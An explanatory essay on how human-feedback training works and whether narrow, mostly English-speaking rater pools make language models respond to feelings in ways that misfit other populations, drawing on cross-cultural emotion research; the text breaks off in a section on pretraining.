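# Whether AI trained without diverse human feedback misfits the emotional values of different populations

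## How human feedback shapes a language model, and whose feedback it has been

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text will continue. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further to answer people rather than just continue their text. In much of this further training, a person or another model compares several possible replies and marks the best one. People use these assistants for help with code and taxes, but also to talk about grief, shame and pride. Populations differ in what they consider good to feel, show and receive from others, so a reply to a sad message that one group thinks is good may not seem good to another.

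The claim is that a model tuned without feedback from many populations will respond to feelings in ways that suit some people and misfit others. It raises three questions: whether this misfit exists, whether it comes from missing feedback or from something else, such as the text the model first learned from, and what should be done about it. Giving each population the replies it prefers is not obviously the right remedy. These questions are hard to discuss without knowing how raters' choices get into a model and who the raters have been.

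### From pretraining to a finished assistant

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers feed the model a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts that text well. Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that a model at this stage tends to reproduce the patterns in its text, including harmful and biased ones. It can write a condolence letter, an insult or a sermon, but training has not yet made any of these its default.

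Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the classic way of setting the default. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. Contractors wrote good answers to the roughly 13,000 prompts in the training set, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The model then produced between four and nine replies to each of some 33,000 further prompts, and contractors ranked them from best to worst. A ranking of nine replies yields 36 pieces of preference data, each recording that a contractor judged one reply better than another.

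Preference data cannot cover every reply a model might give, so the researchers fitted a reward model. This is a second network that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number, a prediction of how good raters would judge the reply to be. The Bradley-Terry formula links these numbers to choices. If r(X) and r(Y) are the rewards of two replies to the same prompt, the chance that a rater prefers Y is

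P(Y beats X) = σ(r(Y) − r(X)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(Y) − r(X))))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Equal rewards mean even odds. A lead of 1 gives Y about a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the choices that raters actually made come out as probable as possible. Only the gaps count: adding ten to the reward of every reply leaves all the probabilities where they were. The formula also has a place for the prompt and the reply but none for the rater, so when two people disagree about the same pair, the fit treats their disagreement as noise around one score.

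In the last step, the assistant writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the assistant's parameters to favour replies that score higher. Too much of this can produce high-scoring text that reads badly, so developers subtract a penalty that grows as the assistant moves away from the starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the ideal solution to this trade-off, in which the tuned model gives each reply its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Here r is the reply's reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Tuning can turn a moderate preference among raters into a much stronger one in the assistant. If β = 0.5 and raters choose one of two initially equally likely replies 73% of the time, that reply's reward is one point higher, and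 after tuning it is about seven times as likely as the other.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the assistant directly on the pairs of replies that raters compared, without a separate reward model. This is possible because the reward determines the ideal tuned model, so the reward can be calculated from the tuned model's probabilities, apart from a constant that cancels out when two replies are compared. Each training step makes the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the largest corrections where the assistant currently ranks the pair in the wrong order. DPO is simpler and requires less computation, but it changes little about whose values enter the model, because it uses the same choices by the same raters.

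Developers can also use AI feedback, in which a model judges replies in place of human raters, often guided by written principles. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), for example, Anthropic kept human raters for helpfulness but had a model answer multiple-choice questions about which of two replies was less harmful. The rest of the training stayed the same.

### What a rater decides when the message is about feelings

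Suppose a student tells an assistant that she has failed an exam and feels awful. One candidate reply says that anyone would be upset and that a single result does not define her, then asks whether she would like to talk about it. The other says that many courses allow a resit, and suggests that she find out where she lost marks and draft a study plan tonight. Both replies are accurate, so the rater must instead judge whether comfort should come before advice, how warm a stranger should be, and whether disappointment should be soothed or used as motivation. If raters tend to pick the consoling reply, similar replies earn a higher reward, and the tuned assistant will console other students too, wherever they live.

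*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) prints two models' answers to a user who is feeling depressed and asks what to do. LaMDA, a dialogue model from Google, recommended stand-up comedy on Netflix or YouTube as a way to laugh and forget about it. Anthropic's RLHF-trained model urged professional help, sleep, exercise, time with supportive friends and family, and attention to the positive aspects of life. It ended with "I truly care about you and want to see you happy and healthy." The researchers generated 17 replies to each prompt and printed the one their reward model ranked in the middle, so they did not pick this reply for its warmth. The contrast shows how different two well-meant answers can be, but it does not isolate what the raters contributed, because the models differed in far more than their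 raters.

Researchers' instructions also influence raters' choices. Anthropic left raters largely to their own sense of what is helpful, but its written guidance told them that when a user describes a difficult personal situation, "helping might involve showing empathy and understanding", and that the assistant should always be polite and friendly. The guidance used a friend or a subject expert as the standard of help. For borderline cases in the final evaluation of InstructGPT, OpenAI instead told raters to consider which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. Friends and customer assistants comfort people differently, and in both projects the researchers wrote the comparison into the instructions.

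Little of the early feedback data seems to have concerned feelings, though the exact share is hard to determine. Among the customer prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model, 45.6% asked for a piece of writing and 8.4% were chat, and the published breakdown has no category for emotional support. In the test set, 3.9% of prompts asked for advice. *Value Imprint* (2024), an audit of the human values in open preference datasets from Anthropic and OpenAI, found that information seeking and wisdom or knowledge were the most represented values and that prosocial values were underrepresented. The way an early assistant responded to a grieving user may therefore have depended on fairly few direct comparisons of such responses, plus whatever carried over from raters' preferences about other kinds of reply.

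### Who the raters have been

The best-documented pools of raters date from 2020 to 2023. OpenAI surveyed the raters for its 2020 paper *Learning to summarize from human feedback* and found a range of nationalities and ethnicities, though the raters were more likely to be White and American.

To train InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling firm Scale AI. Nineteen of them answered a voluntary, anonymous survey, of whom 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, or about four, four and three people. Ouyang and colleagues give no figures for the rest of the team. Although the surveyed contractors came from several countries, over 96% of the data was in English, and the researchers suspected that the true share was 99% or higher.

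InstructGPT's raters were not all American, but their nationalities are a poor guide to their judgments because OpenAI favoured contractors who agreed with its own researchers. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model outputs, and OpenAI applied a soft cutoff at 75% agreement with the researchers. Coyne would call this use of raters extension, because they extend the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time to decide. He contrasts it with treating raters as evidence, about the facts or about what a community thinks, and with giving them authority as representatives of the public. Ouyang and colleagues write that their procedure aligned the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)". They also include the customers whose prompts they used, many of whom came off a waiting list that had begun with OpenAI employees.

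OpenAI ran two checks on whether other raters would have chosen differently. It hired a second set of contractors who had produced no training data and had not gone through the screening, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original team. It also split its raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for raters in the training groups. This is decent evidence that the model had not learned only the preferences of 40 people. But the second set of contractors came from the same vendors, and the checks covered many kinds of task, so the results are weak evidence of how a different population would judge a reply to bad news. Raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but most comparisons had only one rater, for reasons of cost,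 so the data reveal little about disagreement.

Anthropic drew its raters mainly from US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. At one stage roughly 20 workers had supplied about 80% of the data. Bai and colleagues had tried the international workforce and found the quality considerably lower, though they relied on spot checks and not a systematic study. They selected workers for the sophistication and variety of their written conversations and did not screen for agreement with researchers, and the two groups agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. Anthropic's selection therefore favored people who write fluent and interesting English, whereas OpenAI's screening tended to copy its own staff's preferences.

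DeepMind's dialogue agent, described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), had a larger but narrower pool of raters, all of whom lived in the United Kingdom and spoke English as a first language. The figures below cover the raters who answered each project's survey. Anthropic gave the priority tasks to its select workers, while its general workers mostly tried to provoke harmful replies.

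| Rater pool | Source | Survey answers | Women | White | Under 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT contractors | Ouyang and colleagues | 19 | 44% | 32% | 74% |
| Anthropic, select workers | Bai and colleagues | 28 | 46% | 68% | 46% |
| Anthropic, general workers | Bai and colleagues | 115 | 52% | 82% | 25% |
| DeepMind dialogue agent | *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* | 533 | 54% | 81% | 48% |

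Gender is close to even in every pool, and age and ethnicity vary a good deal, but English is common to all of them. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), whose own 1,500 raters came from many countries, compares the demographics of five early projects. Only 716 people across the five had answered a survey, and 533 of those were DeepMind's British residents. The tables for InstructGPT, Anthropic and DeepMind don't record raters' religion, upbringing, or views on when to console and when to be blunt. Demographic tables showing that raters were mostly White and American therefore don't establish that they preferred cheerful reassurance.

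OpenAssistant, a project that the German non-profit LAION began in 2022, used an open call for volunteers instead. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers wrote, rated and ranked messages in 35 languages. The dataset card (OpenAssistant, 2023) lists 161,443 messages, of which about 45% are in English, 27% in Spanish, 6% in Russian and 3% in German. Spanish has such a large share largely because prominent figures in Spanish-language machine learning publicised the project. Of the 270 contributors who answered a survey on the project's Discord server, 89.1% were men, and the median age was 26. People active on Discord were more likely to respond, so the true figures may be less extreme. Kilcher and colleagues also found that a small number of heavy users supplied a significant proportion of the data, and they expect it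 to reflect those users' values more strongly. The project's guidelines also asked volunteers to write replies that were polite, concise and friendly.

Small pools of annotators are also used outside American companies. Peking University had 28 internal annotators build its PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, according to the Stanford University survey *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

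### What laboratories disclose in 2025 and 2026

Much less has been published about who rates the assistants people use now. A May 2026 review of preference data sources by Ziems and colleagues describes the rater pools behind several datasets, most of them from 2022 and 2023, but gives no rater demographics for any commercial assistant released in 2025 or 2026. Some laboratories may have published this information elsewhere, but the gap means that claims about who rates today's assistants often rely on figures from systems several generations old. Coyne found that technical reports often give only a partial justification, or none, for their choice of raters, instructions and ways of combining judgments.

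The range of people whose feedback shapes language models may have widened. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), OpenAI discloses few details about how it trains on human feedback, but by January 2024 ordinary users in 193 countries could rate its models' replies. However, knowing who can give feedback is only weak evidence of who does, and a user's rating shapes a model only if the developer trains on it. Chatbot Arena, a public site where volunteers compare replies from two anonymous models, covers 96 languages, but the vast majority of its data is in English. Meta went further for its Community Alignment dataset by deliberately recruiting raters in five countries.

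AI feedback makes the rater pool even harder to describe. According to Ziems and colleagues, it shifts decisions from the people who supply ratings to the judging model and whoever writes its prompts. Even if a laboratory published a full table of its human raters, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2022, readers would still need to know what share of the comparisons those people made.

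## What emotional values are and how they differ between populations

Emotional values are what a person or population considers good to feel, show and receive from others in a situation. One mourner may think it right to feel grief fully, stay composed at the funeral and have quiet company afterwards. Another may want to remember the dead with laughter and hear from friends that life goes on. How a rater judges a reply to bad news depends partly on these values.

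### How emotional values differ from recognition, needs, morals and opinions

Emotion recognition means identifying what someone feels. Two raters may agree that a student who failed her exam is disappointed, yet prefer different replies to her. A model can therefore identify every emotion correctly and still reply in a way its user dislikes.

Emotional needs are what people require to be well, whether or not they value it. Stanford Magazine's *Joy to the World* gives the example of lithium, a drug for bipolar disorder that flattens the exhilarating high of mania. American patients are reluctant to take it, while patients in Hong Kong comply much better. The illness creates the same need in both places, but patients may prize the high differently. The comparison is informal, and differences in medical care could also explain the gap in compliance.

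Moral values concern what people owe one another and which acts are right. A nurse may believe her colleague is right to be angry at a negligent doctor and still wish the colleague would not show that anger in front of patients. Moral and emotional values overlap when a moral tradition judges feelings themselves, such as by condemning envy even if nobody acts on it.

Opinions are judgments about what is true or what should happen. Two people who disagree about divorce law may want the same kind of comfort when their own marriages end. Whether chatbots are trustworthy is also an opinion, so surveys of trust in AI are only indirect evidence of how people want an AI to respond to their feelings.

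### Ideal affect: the feelings people want to have

Tsai, Knutson and Fung (2006), in *Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation*, distinguished ideal affect, the states people want to feel, from actual affect, the states they do feel. They proposed that culture influences ideal affect more than actual affect. In their questionnaire, the Affect Valuation Index, respondents rate states such as excited, calm and sad on a five-point scale, once for how much they feel each state in a typical week and once for how much they would ideally like to feel it. European Americans and Asian Americans valued excitement and similar high-energy pleasant states more than Hong Kong Chinese did. Hong Kong Chinese and Asian Americans valued calm and similar low-energy pleasant states more than European Americans did.

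The researchers traced this difference to whether people try to influence others or adjust to them. Influencing others takes action, and action raises bodily arousal, so people who want to influence others should value excitement. Adjusting to others means holding back and attending to what they want, which is easier in a calm state. Tsai, Miao and colleagues (2007), in *Influence and Adjustment Goals*, surveyed 568 students in the United States and Hong Kong, then ran three experiments that manipulated participants' goals. They concluded that these goals account for differences in ideal affect both within and between American and Chinese settings.

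Children seem to learn ideal affect early, partly from stories. Tsai and her co-authors describe related work in which best-selling American storybooks showed more excited faces and wider smiles than Taiwanese ones. American and Taiwanese children preferred exciting activities more after brief exposure to an exciting storybook than after a calm one.

The largest body of evidence comes from *A Meta-Analytic Review of Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which pooled individual answers from 31,034 people in 124 datasets collected between 2002 and 2023. Of these people, 20,798 were included in a comparison of European Americans, East Asian Americans and East Asians. Because people in some cultures use the ends of a rating scale more than people in others, the researchers scored each emotional state relative to the respondent's own average.

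European Americans still valued excitement more than East Asians did, but they now also valued calm slightly more, reversing the earlier gap. Their ratings of calm had risen by about 0.009 points a year, or a little under 0.2 points over two decades. The researchers suggest that terrorism, financial crises, social media or the spread of meditation may have made calm more attractive, but they did not test these explanations. In the studies by Tsai's own team, the two groups did not differ in how much they valued calm. The findings therefore support only the first part of the popular summary that Americans want excitement and East Asians want calm.

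The table below lists some of the gaps. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. The last column converts d into the probability that a random person from the first group values the state more than a random person from the second, assuming that both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

| First group and second group | State valued more by the first group | d (Tsai and colleagues) | Chance that the first person values it more |
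|---|---|---|---|
| European Americans, East Asians | Excited, enthusiastic, elated | 0.32 | 59% |
| European Americans, East Asians | Calm, peaceful, relaxed | 0.15 | 54% |
| East Asians, European Americans | Dull, sleepy, sluggish | 0.51 | 64% |
| European Americans, East Asians | Positive states over negative ones | 0.48 | 63% |
| Chinese, Japanese | Excited, enthusiastic, elated | 0.53 | 65% |
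| South Koreans, Japanese | Excited, enthusiastic, elated | 0.85 | 73% |

The third row shows that East Asians rejected dullness less firmly than European Americans did, though both groups rated it well below their own average. The larger differences between the groups are in how unwelcome they find bad feelings, which may matter more for comforting someone than the better-known contrast between excitement and calm. The groups differed less in what they actually felt, with no gap above d = 0.19.

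Individuals within each group vary far more than the group averages do. With two groups of equal size, a d of 0.32 means group membership accounts for about 2.5% of the variation in how much people value excitement. The gap between South Koreans and Japanese is more than twice the gap between European Americans and East Asians, although only 589 of the participants were in South Korea.

Age and gender matter about as much as culture for some of these states. Women valued calm more than men by 0.063 points, almost exactly the gap between European Americans and East Asians. The value people placed on excitement fell by about 0.006 points with each year of age. Over 40 years, that comes to roughly 0.3 standard deviations, close to the cultural gap in excitement. If most raters are in their twenties, they could therefore misjudge how much older users in their own country value excitement about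 as badly as they could for users on another continent.

These figures all come from questionnaires, and people do not always act on the values they report. Tsai and colleagues describe economic games in which East Asians invested more in partners who looked calm than in neutral ones, as their answers would predict. European Americans said they valued calm more than excitement but gave equally to calm and excited partners. Someone who reports wanting calm may therefore still choose the more excited of two AI replies.

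### Display rules and the emotions people show

People may want to feel one thing and believe they should show another. Psychologists call beliefs about which emotions to show in specific situations "display rules", and researchers such as Paul Ekman and David Matsumoto have measured them with questionnaires. In many East Asian settings, people preserve harmony by restraining emotional expression. Latin American cultures often pursue harmony through open warmth, an ideal known in Spanish as *simpatía*. *Who Emphasizes Positivity?* (Senft, Campos and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a model that stresses both the benefits of positivity for relationships and the costs of negativity. Display rules also make messages harder to interpret, because a user who describes a disaster in flat sentences may be deeply upset but following a rule about what to show a stranger.

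In 2006, Shinobu Kitayama, Batja Mesquita and Mayumi Karasawa distinguished engaging emotions, such as friendliness and guilt, which tie a person to others, from disengaging emotions, such as pride and anger, which assert the person's separateness. Each kind includes both pleasant and unpleasant emotions. According to Penn State's *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory*, Japanese and American participants recalled the most emotional episode of each day for 14 days and rated how strongly they had felt 27 emotions during it. The Japanese reported engaging emotions more strongly than disengaging ones, and the Americans reported the reverse.

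Cristina Salvador, Kitayama and colleagues extended the comparison to Latin America in *Emotionally Expressive Interdependence in Latin America* (2024). Their first study covered 598 people in Chile, Mexico and the United States, where the participants were European American. Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, who later gave the same survey to language models, describe its design in *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026). Participants imagined four everyday situations and rated on a six-point scale how strongly they would express each of 12 emotions. Four were engaging (closeness to others, friendly feelings, shame and guilt), four were disengaging (self-esteem, pride, anger and frustration), and four were basic emotions, such as calm and unhappiness.

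With positive and negative emotions combined, Latin Americans expressed engaging emotions more than disengaging ones, and European Americans did the opposite. But both groups expressed positive engaging emotions more than positive disengaging ones, and this gap was wider among Latin Americans. Both also expressed negative disengaging emotions more than negative engaging ones, and this gap was wider among European Americans. Latin Americans were more expressive overall, and expressed even disengaging emotions more strongly than European Americans did.

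The emotions people expressed also depended on the situation. Latin Americans expressed closeness and friendliness especially when something bad had happened to someone else. European Americans favoured emotions such as pride, especially when things had gone well for them. People in Mexico City may therefore respond warmly to a friend's misfortune more readily than people in Ohio, who may respond better to a reply that celebrates a personal success.

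A second study repeated the comparison with Colombians and added Japanese participants in Japan. It had about 550 participants, according to the University of Michigan's *Emotional expression is about fostering connections, not asserting individuality* (2023). It again found the differences between Latin and European Americans. The Japanese participants expressed positive emotions less than either group but were more inclined to express guilt and shame.

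Both studies asked people about emotions they would express themselves. The results are good evidence that norms for showing emotion differ, but they don't show what each group would like to hear from a friend or a machine. For example, a person who rarely expresses pride might still enjoy praise.

### The case for shared emotions

In the best-known case for universal emotions, Ekman proposed that people everywhere express certain basic emotions with the same facial movements. He found that members of an isolated community in New Guinea matched photographs of faces to emotional stories much as people elsewhere did. Later researchers challenged this work, partly because participants who have to choose from a short list tend to agree more than those who answer in their own words.

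This dispute is mostly about how people express and recognize emotions, so it cannot settle whether emotional values differ. Even if everyone can read a sad face, people can still disagree about whether to cheer up a sad person or leave them alone. Ekman's position also allows for a good deal of cultural difference, because people may share an emotion and its facial expression but learn different display rules, which govern when to show it.

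Evidence about what people want to feel and what evokes their emotions bears more directly on values, and it shows many similarities between populations. In the meta-analysis by Tsai and colleagues, European Americans, East Asian Americans and East Asians all wanted to feel more positive and less negative than they actually did. In *What elicits love and gratitude?*, Liu, Espinosa and Salvador (2025) asked 99 European Americans, 100 Chinese and 97 Chileans to recall situations that made them feel love or gratitude. The three groups shared themes such as romantic affection, though their answers also varied by culture.

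Wanting to feel better is different from wanting to feel as good as possible. *Happiness maximization appears to be a culturally specific preference* (Dolan, 2025) reports on research suggesting that mainly people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies put feeling good ahead of everything else. This fits the finding that European Americans favour positive over negative states more strongly than East Asians do. An AI that offers a grieving person some relief may be welcome almost everywhere, but one that steers every conversation towards happiness probably suits fewer people.

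### Problems with the individualist and collectivist contrast

Much of this research starts by dividing cultures into individualist ones, which emphasise the independent self, and collectivist ones, which emphasise ties to others. Psychologists have usually illustrated this division by comparing North Americans with East Asians, and it fits Latin Americans badly. Salvador et al. (2025), in *Self-Enhancement in Latin America*, point out that Latin Americans, whom psychologists often describe as collectivist, also show emotional expressiveness, positivity and a regard for uniqueness and self-interest. Researchers had historically attributed those traits to independent European Americans.

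Some researchers recognise several kinds of interdependence. *Neural Evidence for Cultural Variation in Emotion* notes that people with Latin American backgrounds share some features of interdependence with East Asians but resemble European Americans in their expressiveness. In *Understanding Latine Well-Being*, Espinosa and Salvador (2026) suggest that this blend of connection, positivity and expressiveness may promote resilience and health. In the *Annual Review of Psychology*, Kitayama and Salvador describe Arab, East Asian, Latin American and South Asian zones, each with its own practices and ways of thinking. These broad zones still hide a lot of variety, such as the differences between South Koreans and Japanese.

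The evidence also covers populations very unevenly. More than half of the 31,034 participants in the meta-analysis by Tsai and colleagues were in the United States, and about a quarter were in East Asia. Brazil, Mexico and Colombia together had 1,105 participants, and Ghana, the only African country, had 208. The researchers did not compare averages for the countries with only a few hundred participants, and they were still collecting data in India. For most of the world's population, there are few measurements of ideal affect to check a language model against.

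### What people want from AI

People may want something different from a machine than from a friend. For *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024), Ge, Xu and colleagues asked European Americans, African Americans and Chinese people to imagine their ideal future AI. European Americans preferred more control over AI. They also wanted it to have little autonomy or spontaneity and no emotion, and to provide care without needing any. Chinese respondents cared less about control and more about connection, and were more open to an AI that could influence people. African Americans' answers shared features with those of both other groups, which the researchers had expected because African American culture combines independent and interdependent ideas of the self.

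If these preferences extend to present-day assistants, a reply such as "I truly care about you", which Anthropic's early model gave to a depressed user, might please Chinese users more than European American users. This is an extrapolation because Ge and colleagues asked about imagined systems and describe their evidence as preliminary.

According to *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners* (Setionago, 2025), Dunigan Folk, Chenxi Wu and Steven Heine surveyed 675 students in Canada and 984 adults in China, Japan and the United States. Chinese and Japanese adults viewed conversations between people and chatbots more positively than American adults did. In Canada, students of East Asian heritage were less uncomfortable than students of European heritage with the idea of other people bonding with a chatbot. East Asian students born outside Canada expected to enjoy a conversation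 with a chatbot more than those born there did, which suggests that upbringing matters as well as heritage.

Folk and his co-authors attribute part of the difference to anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human qualities in nonhuman things, which was stronger among the Chinese and Japanese participants. Greater exposure to social chatbots did not fully explain the results. Participants judged hypothetical conversations, so the findings are better evidence of how open people are to chatbots than of which replies they would like in a real conversation.

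The best data on actual use come from Europe and the United States. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,641 people in seven countries in November 2025 about using language models for emotional support. 59% had done so in the United Kingdom, 49% in Spain and about 20% in France, Germany and the Netherlands. Users most often wanted help with stress and anxiety (49%), encouragement or motivation (43%), or a way to process their emotions (41%). About 30% sought support with relationships, and 18% wanted company when they were lonely. They rated constant availability, low cost and freedom from human judgment as the main benefits.

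The differences between countries in this survey are hard to interpret. Participants came from a commercial online panel, and the British and American ones tended to be younger, better educated and higher in self-reported social status, so the percentages may not match national rates. The contrast between individualist and collectivist countries does not explain the pattern. The Netherlands scores about as high on standard measures of individualism as the United Kingdom and the United States, yet Dutch users had the least favourable view of AI emotional support and British users the most favourable.

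After accounting for demographics, Amat-Lefort and colleagues also found that country explained only 4.2% of the variance in users' perceived benefits, 5.0% in usage and 6.1% in trust. Users tended to be more positive if they were religious, married or partnered, aged 25 to 44, or of high social status. The researchers conclude that demographics drive most of the variation, but a small country effect does not establish that by itself, because the remaining variance also includes differences between people of the same age, status and religion.

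Users also differ in what makes them trust AI. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up analysis of 1,343 users from the same seven countries, found that British and American users responded more positively to humanlike qualities, including empathy, than continental Europeans did. This may be compatible with the European Americans in Ge and colleagues' study saying that their ideal AI would have no emotion. That study compared them with Chinese respondents, and people who already confide in a chatbot are likely to be more comfortable with a humanlike one than the general public. Privacy affected women's trust more than men's. Older users and those of lower social status relied on practical benefits such as constant availability, and used the systems whether or not they trusted them.

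## The argument that missing feedback leads to emotional misfit

The argument that a model will serve some populations badly depends on how developers collect feedback, because differences in emotional values alone do not show that it will. The phrase "without diverse human feedback" can describe three quite different ways of collecting it.

### Three readings of "without diverse human feedback"

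Training "without diverse human feedback" can mean that the developer uses AI feedback instead of human raters, but people still choose the written principles that guide the AI. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) note in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* that the principles behind Constitutional AI draw on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and on AI laboratories. These principles address cultural difference through instructions such as picking the reply least likely to seem offensive to "a non-western audience". They found one attempt to involve the public in writing such principles, and it included only US citizens.

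The judging model may also have its own biases about emotion. In *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o often marked minor inconveniences as deserving empathy when South Asian annotators did not. As a judge, it might reward sympathy that those annotators would find unwarranted.

Human feedback may also come from a narrow group of raters, as it did in early projects at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (2023) found that most of the articles it reviewed relied on fewer than 100 people to guide or evaluate a model. Recruiting through a large online marketplace does not necessarily widen the group. *Why AI Is WEIRD and Should Not Be This Way* (Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2018 analysis of Mechanical Turk in which 75% of workers were in the United States and 16% in India.

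Finally, even when raters come from many populations, the developer may pool their judgments into one score. Suppose that 60% of raters worldwide would console the student who failed her exam, and 40% would start with a study plan. A single reward model would score consolation higher for everyone, including students in a country where most raters chose the plan. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale think finding more representative raters is fairly straightforward, but that this averaging is one of the problems better recruitment cannot solve.

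### The argument and its two versions

Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Populations differ in their emotional values.
2. A model must respond to feelings in some way, and no way is neutral.
3. Feedback largely settles which way the model responds.
4. A narrow or absent rater pool leaves some populations' values out of the feedback.
5. Nothing later in training or use restores those values.

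Therefore, the model's responses misfit those populations.

Different authors make different parts of this argument. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the philosophers Kristian González Barman, Simon Lohse and Henk de Regt make the fullest case that narrow feedback is harmful. They argue that raters' backgrounds influence the model, so a lack of diversity among raters may leave it "overly geared towards only specific expectations". *Tailored Emotional LLM-Supporter* (2025) makes a related case about emotional support. It gives the example of a model that advises someone in a collectivist culture to cut ties with their family for the sake of personal happiness, without acknowledging the importance of family duty. The user may find this advice offensive or even immoral.

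The premises do not guarantee the conclusion, because a model can satisfy values that its raters never considered. British raters might choose replies that Ghanaian users also like, especially where the two populations want the same thing. The strong version of the argument, that misfit is inevitable, therefore also requires the assumption that the missing populations would have chosen differently. The weak version is only that narrow feedback makes misfit more likely or larger, which can be true even if every premise has exceptions. González Barman and his co-authors claim only the weak version when they write that a lack of diversity "may" have such effects.

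### Variation within populations

One objection is that populations don't have emotional values in any useful sense. Ideal affect, for instance, varies far more within groups than between them. Bhattacharyya and colleagues warn that class, region, indigeneity, generation and migration all shape emotional expression within the United States, Mexico and Chile. A model that treats every Mexican user as typical could serve many of them worse than one that ignores nationality.

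A model can serve one population worse than another on average, even if people within each population disagree. Suppose that 60% of people in country A and 45% in country B prefer consolation to a study plan. A model that always consoles gives 40% of people in A and 55% in B the reply they like less. This difference is the misfit the argument is about, and showing it requires no assumption about what any particular person in B wants. The same reasoning applies to age groups, religions and social classes.

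Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, similarly regard demographic labels as useful for defining a population and checking how a model serves it, but not as evidence that its members share a standard viewpoint. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) goes further and argues that serving people without stereotyping them requires aligning models with individuals. That may be the better goal, but a model that fits its current users well could still misfit populations that rarely use it.

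### Whether a reply can be neutral

A developer might try to avoid the problem by making the model's replies neutral. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that complete political neutrality is impossible because a moderate view is still a political position, and staying silent favours whichever side is stronger. But they agree with the philosopher Joseph Raz that neutrality comes in degrees, and they propose eight ways to approximate it, including refusing to answer, presenting all reasonable views and labelling bias.

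These techniques transfer poorly to grief. A refusal to discuss a death is likely to seem cold, and a list of five ways to think about it could be a burden. A plain, factual reply may suit someone who values composure but disappoint someone who expects warmth.

Encouragement can also offend, even when it seems safe. Lomas, van der Maden and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Emotional Alignment of AI and Humans*, warn that responding to distress with only positive emotions can invalidate it. They describe a chatbot that Singapore's health and education ministries launched in 2022 to support overworked teachers. One user complained that it was "trying to gaslight the teachers" by treating their workload as normal and offering to reframe it positively. This complaint may have had more to do with working conditions than with culture.

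Still, some responses are more neutral than others. A short acknowledgement followed by an open question would probably bother fewer people than a pep talk or a lecture. If so, a developer could keep misfit small without knowing every population's values, which weakens the strong version of the argument.

### What pretraining contributes

Feedback can change a model's emotional tone. Bai and colleagues found that their RLHF-trained models expressed much more positive sentiment towards racial and religious groups than plain language models did. But a model has leanings before it receives any feedback, and these can persist afterward.

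Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about agency, such as "success", while Gemma-based ones favoured words about communion, such as "friends". The differences were moderate (d between 0.40 and 0.43). Earlier work applied the same method to two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. One gave its top score to "Freedom" and the other to "Love".

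The researchers then trained their own reward models on identical data. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed for about the first third of training, then held steady. Closing it seemed to require around 100,000 comparisons or more. When they repeated the experiment with Alibaba's Qwen, even 100,000 did not close its gap with the other two.

Two laboratories could therefore hire the same raters and produce models with different values. Pretraining influences the tuned model through its starting probabilities and, if the reward model inherits leanings, through the rewards. The effect of feedback depends on how much of it there is and how strongly the developer applies it. The contrast between agency and communion resembles the one between disengaging and engaging emotions, but one-word answers are very different from replies to someone in distress.

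Pretraining might also supply the norms that raters leave out. Web text contains condolences from many countries, so a model could learn how people mourn in Seoul without any Korean raters. But a model that has learned a norm won't necessarily follow it by default. It might explain Japanese condolence etiquette correctly when asked, yet console a Japanese user the way an American friend would. Mihalcea and colleagues distinguish between models that lack cultural knowledge and models that have it but fail to recognise when to apply it.

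Ordinary helpfulness training can also weaken values that a model has already learned. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) started with a model given extra training in compassion for animals, which scored 60.2% on 30 English questions about it. After further training on examples of general helpfulness, its score fell to 35.7%. When the original model was trained on code instead, it scored 65.2%, which was not significantly different from its starting score. However, the experiment concerned animals and used example answers rather than raters' choices.

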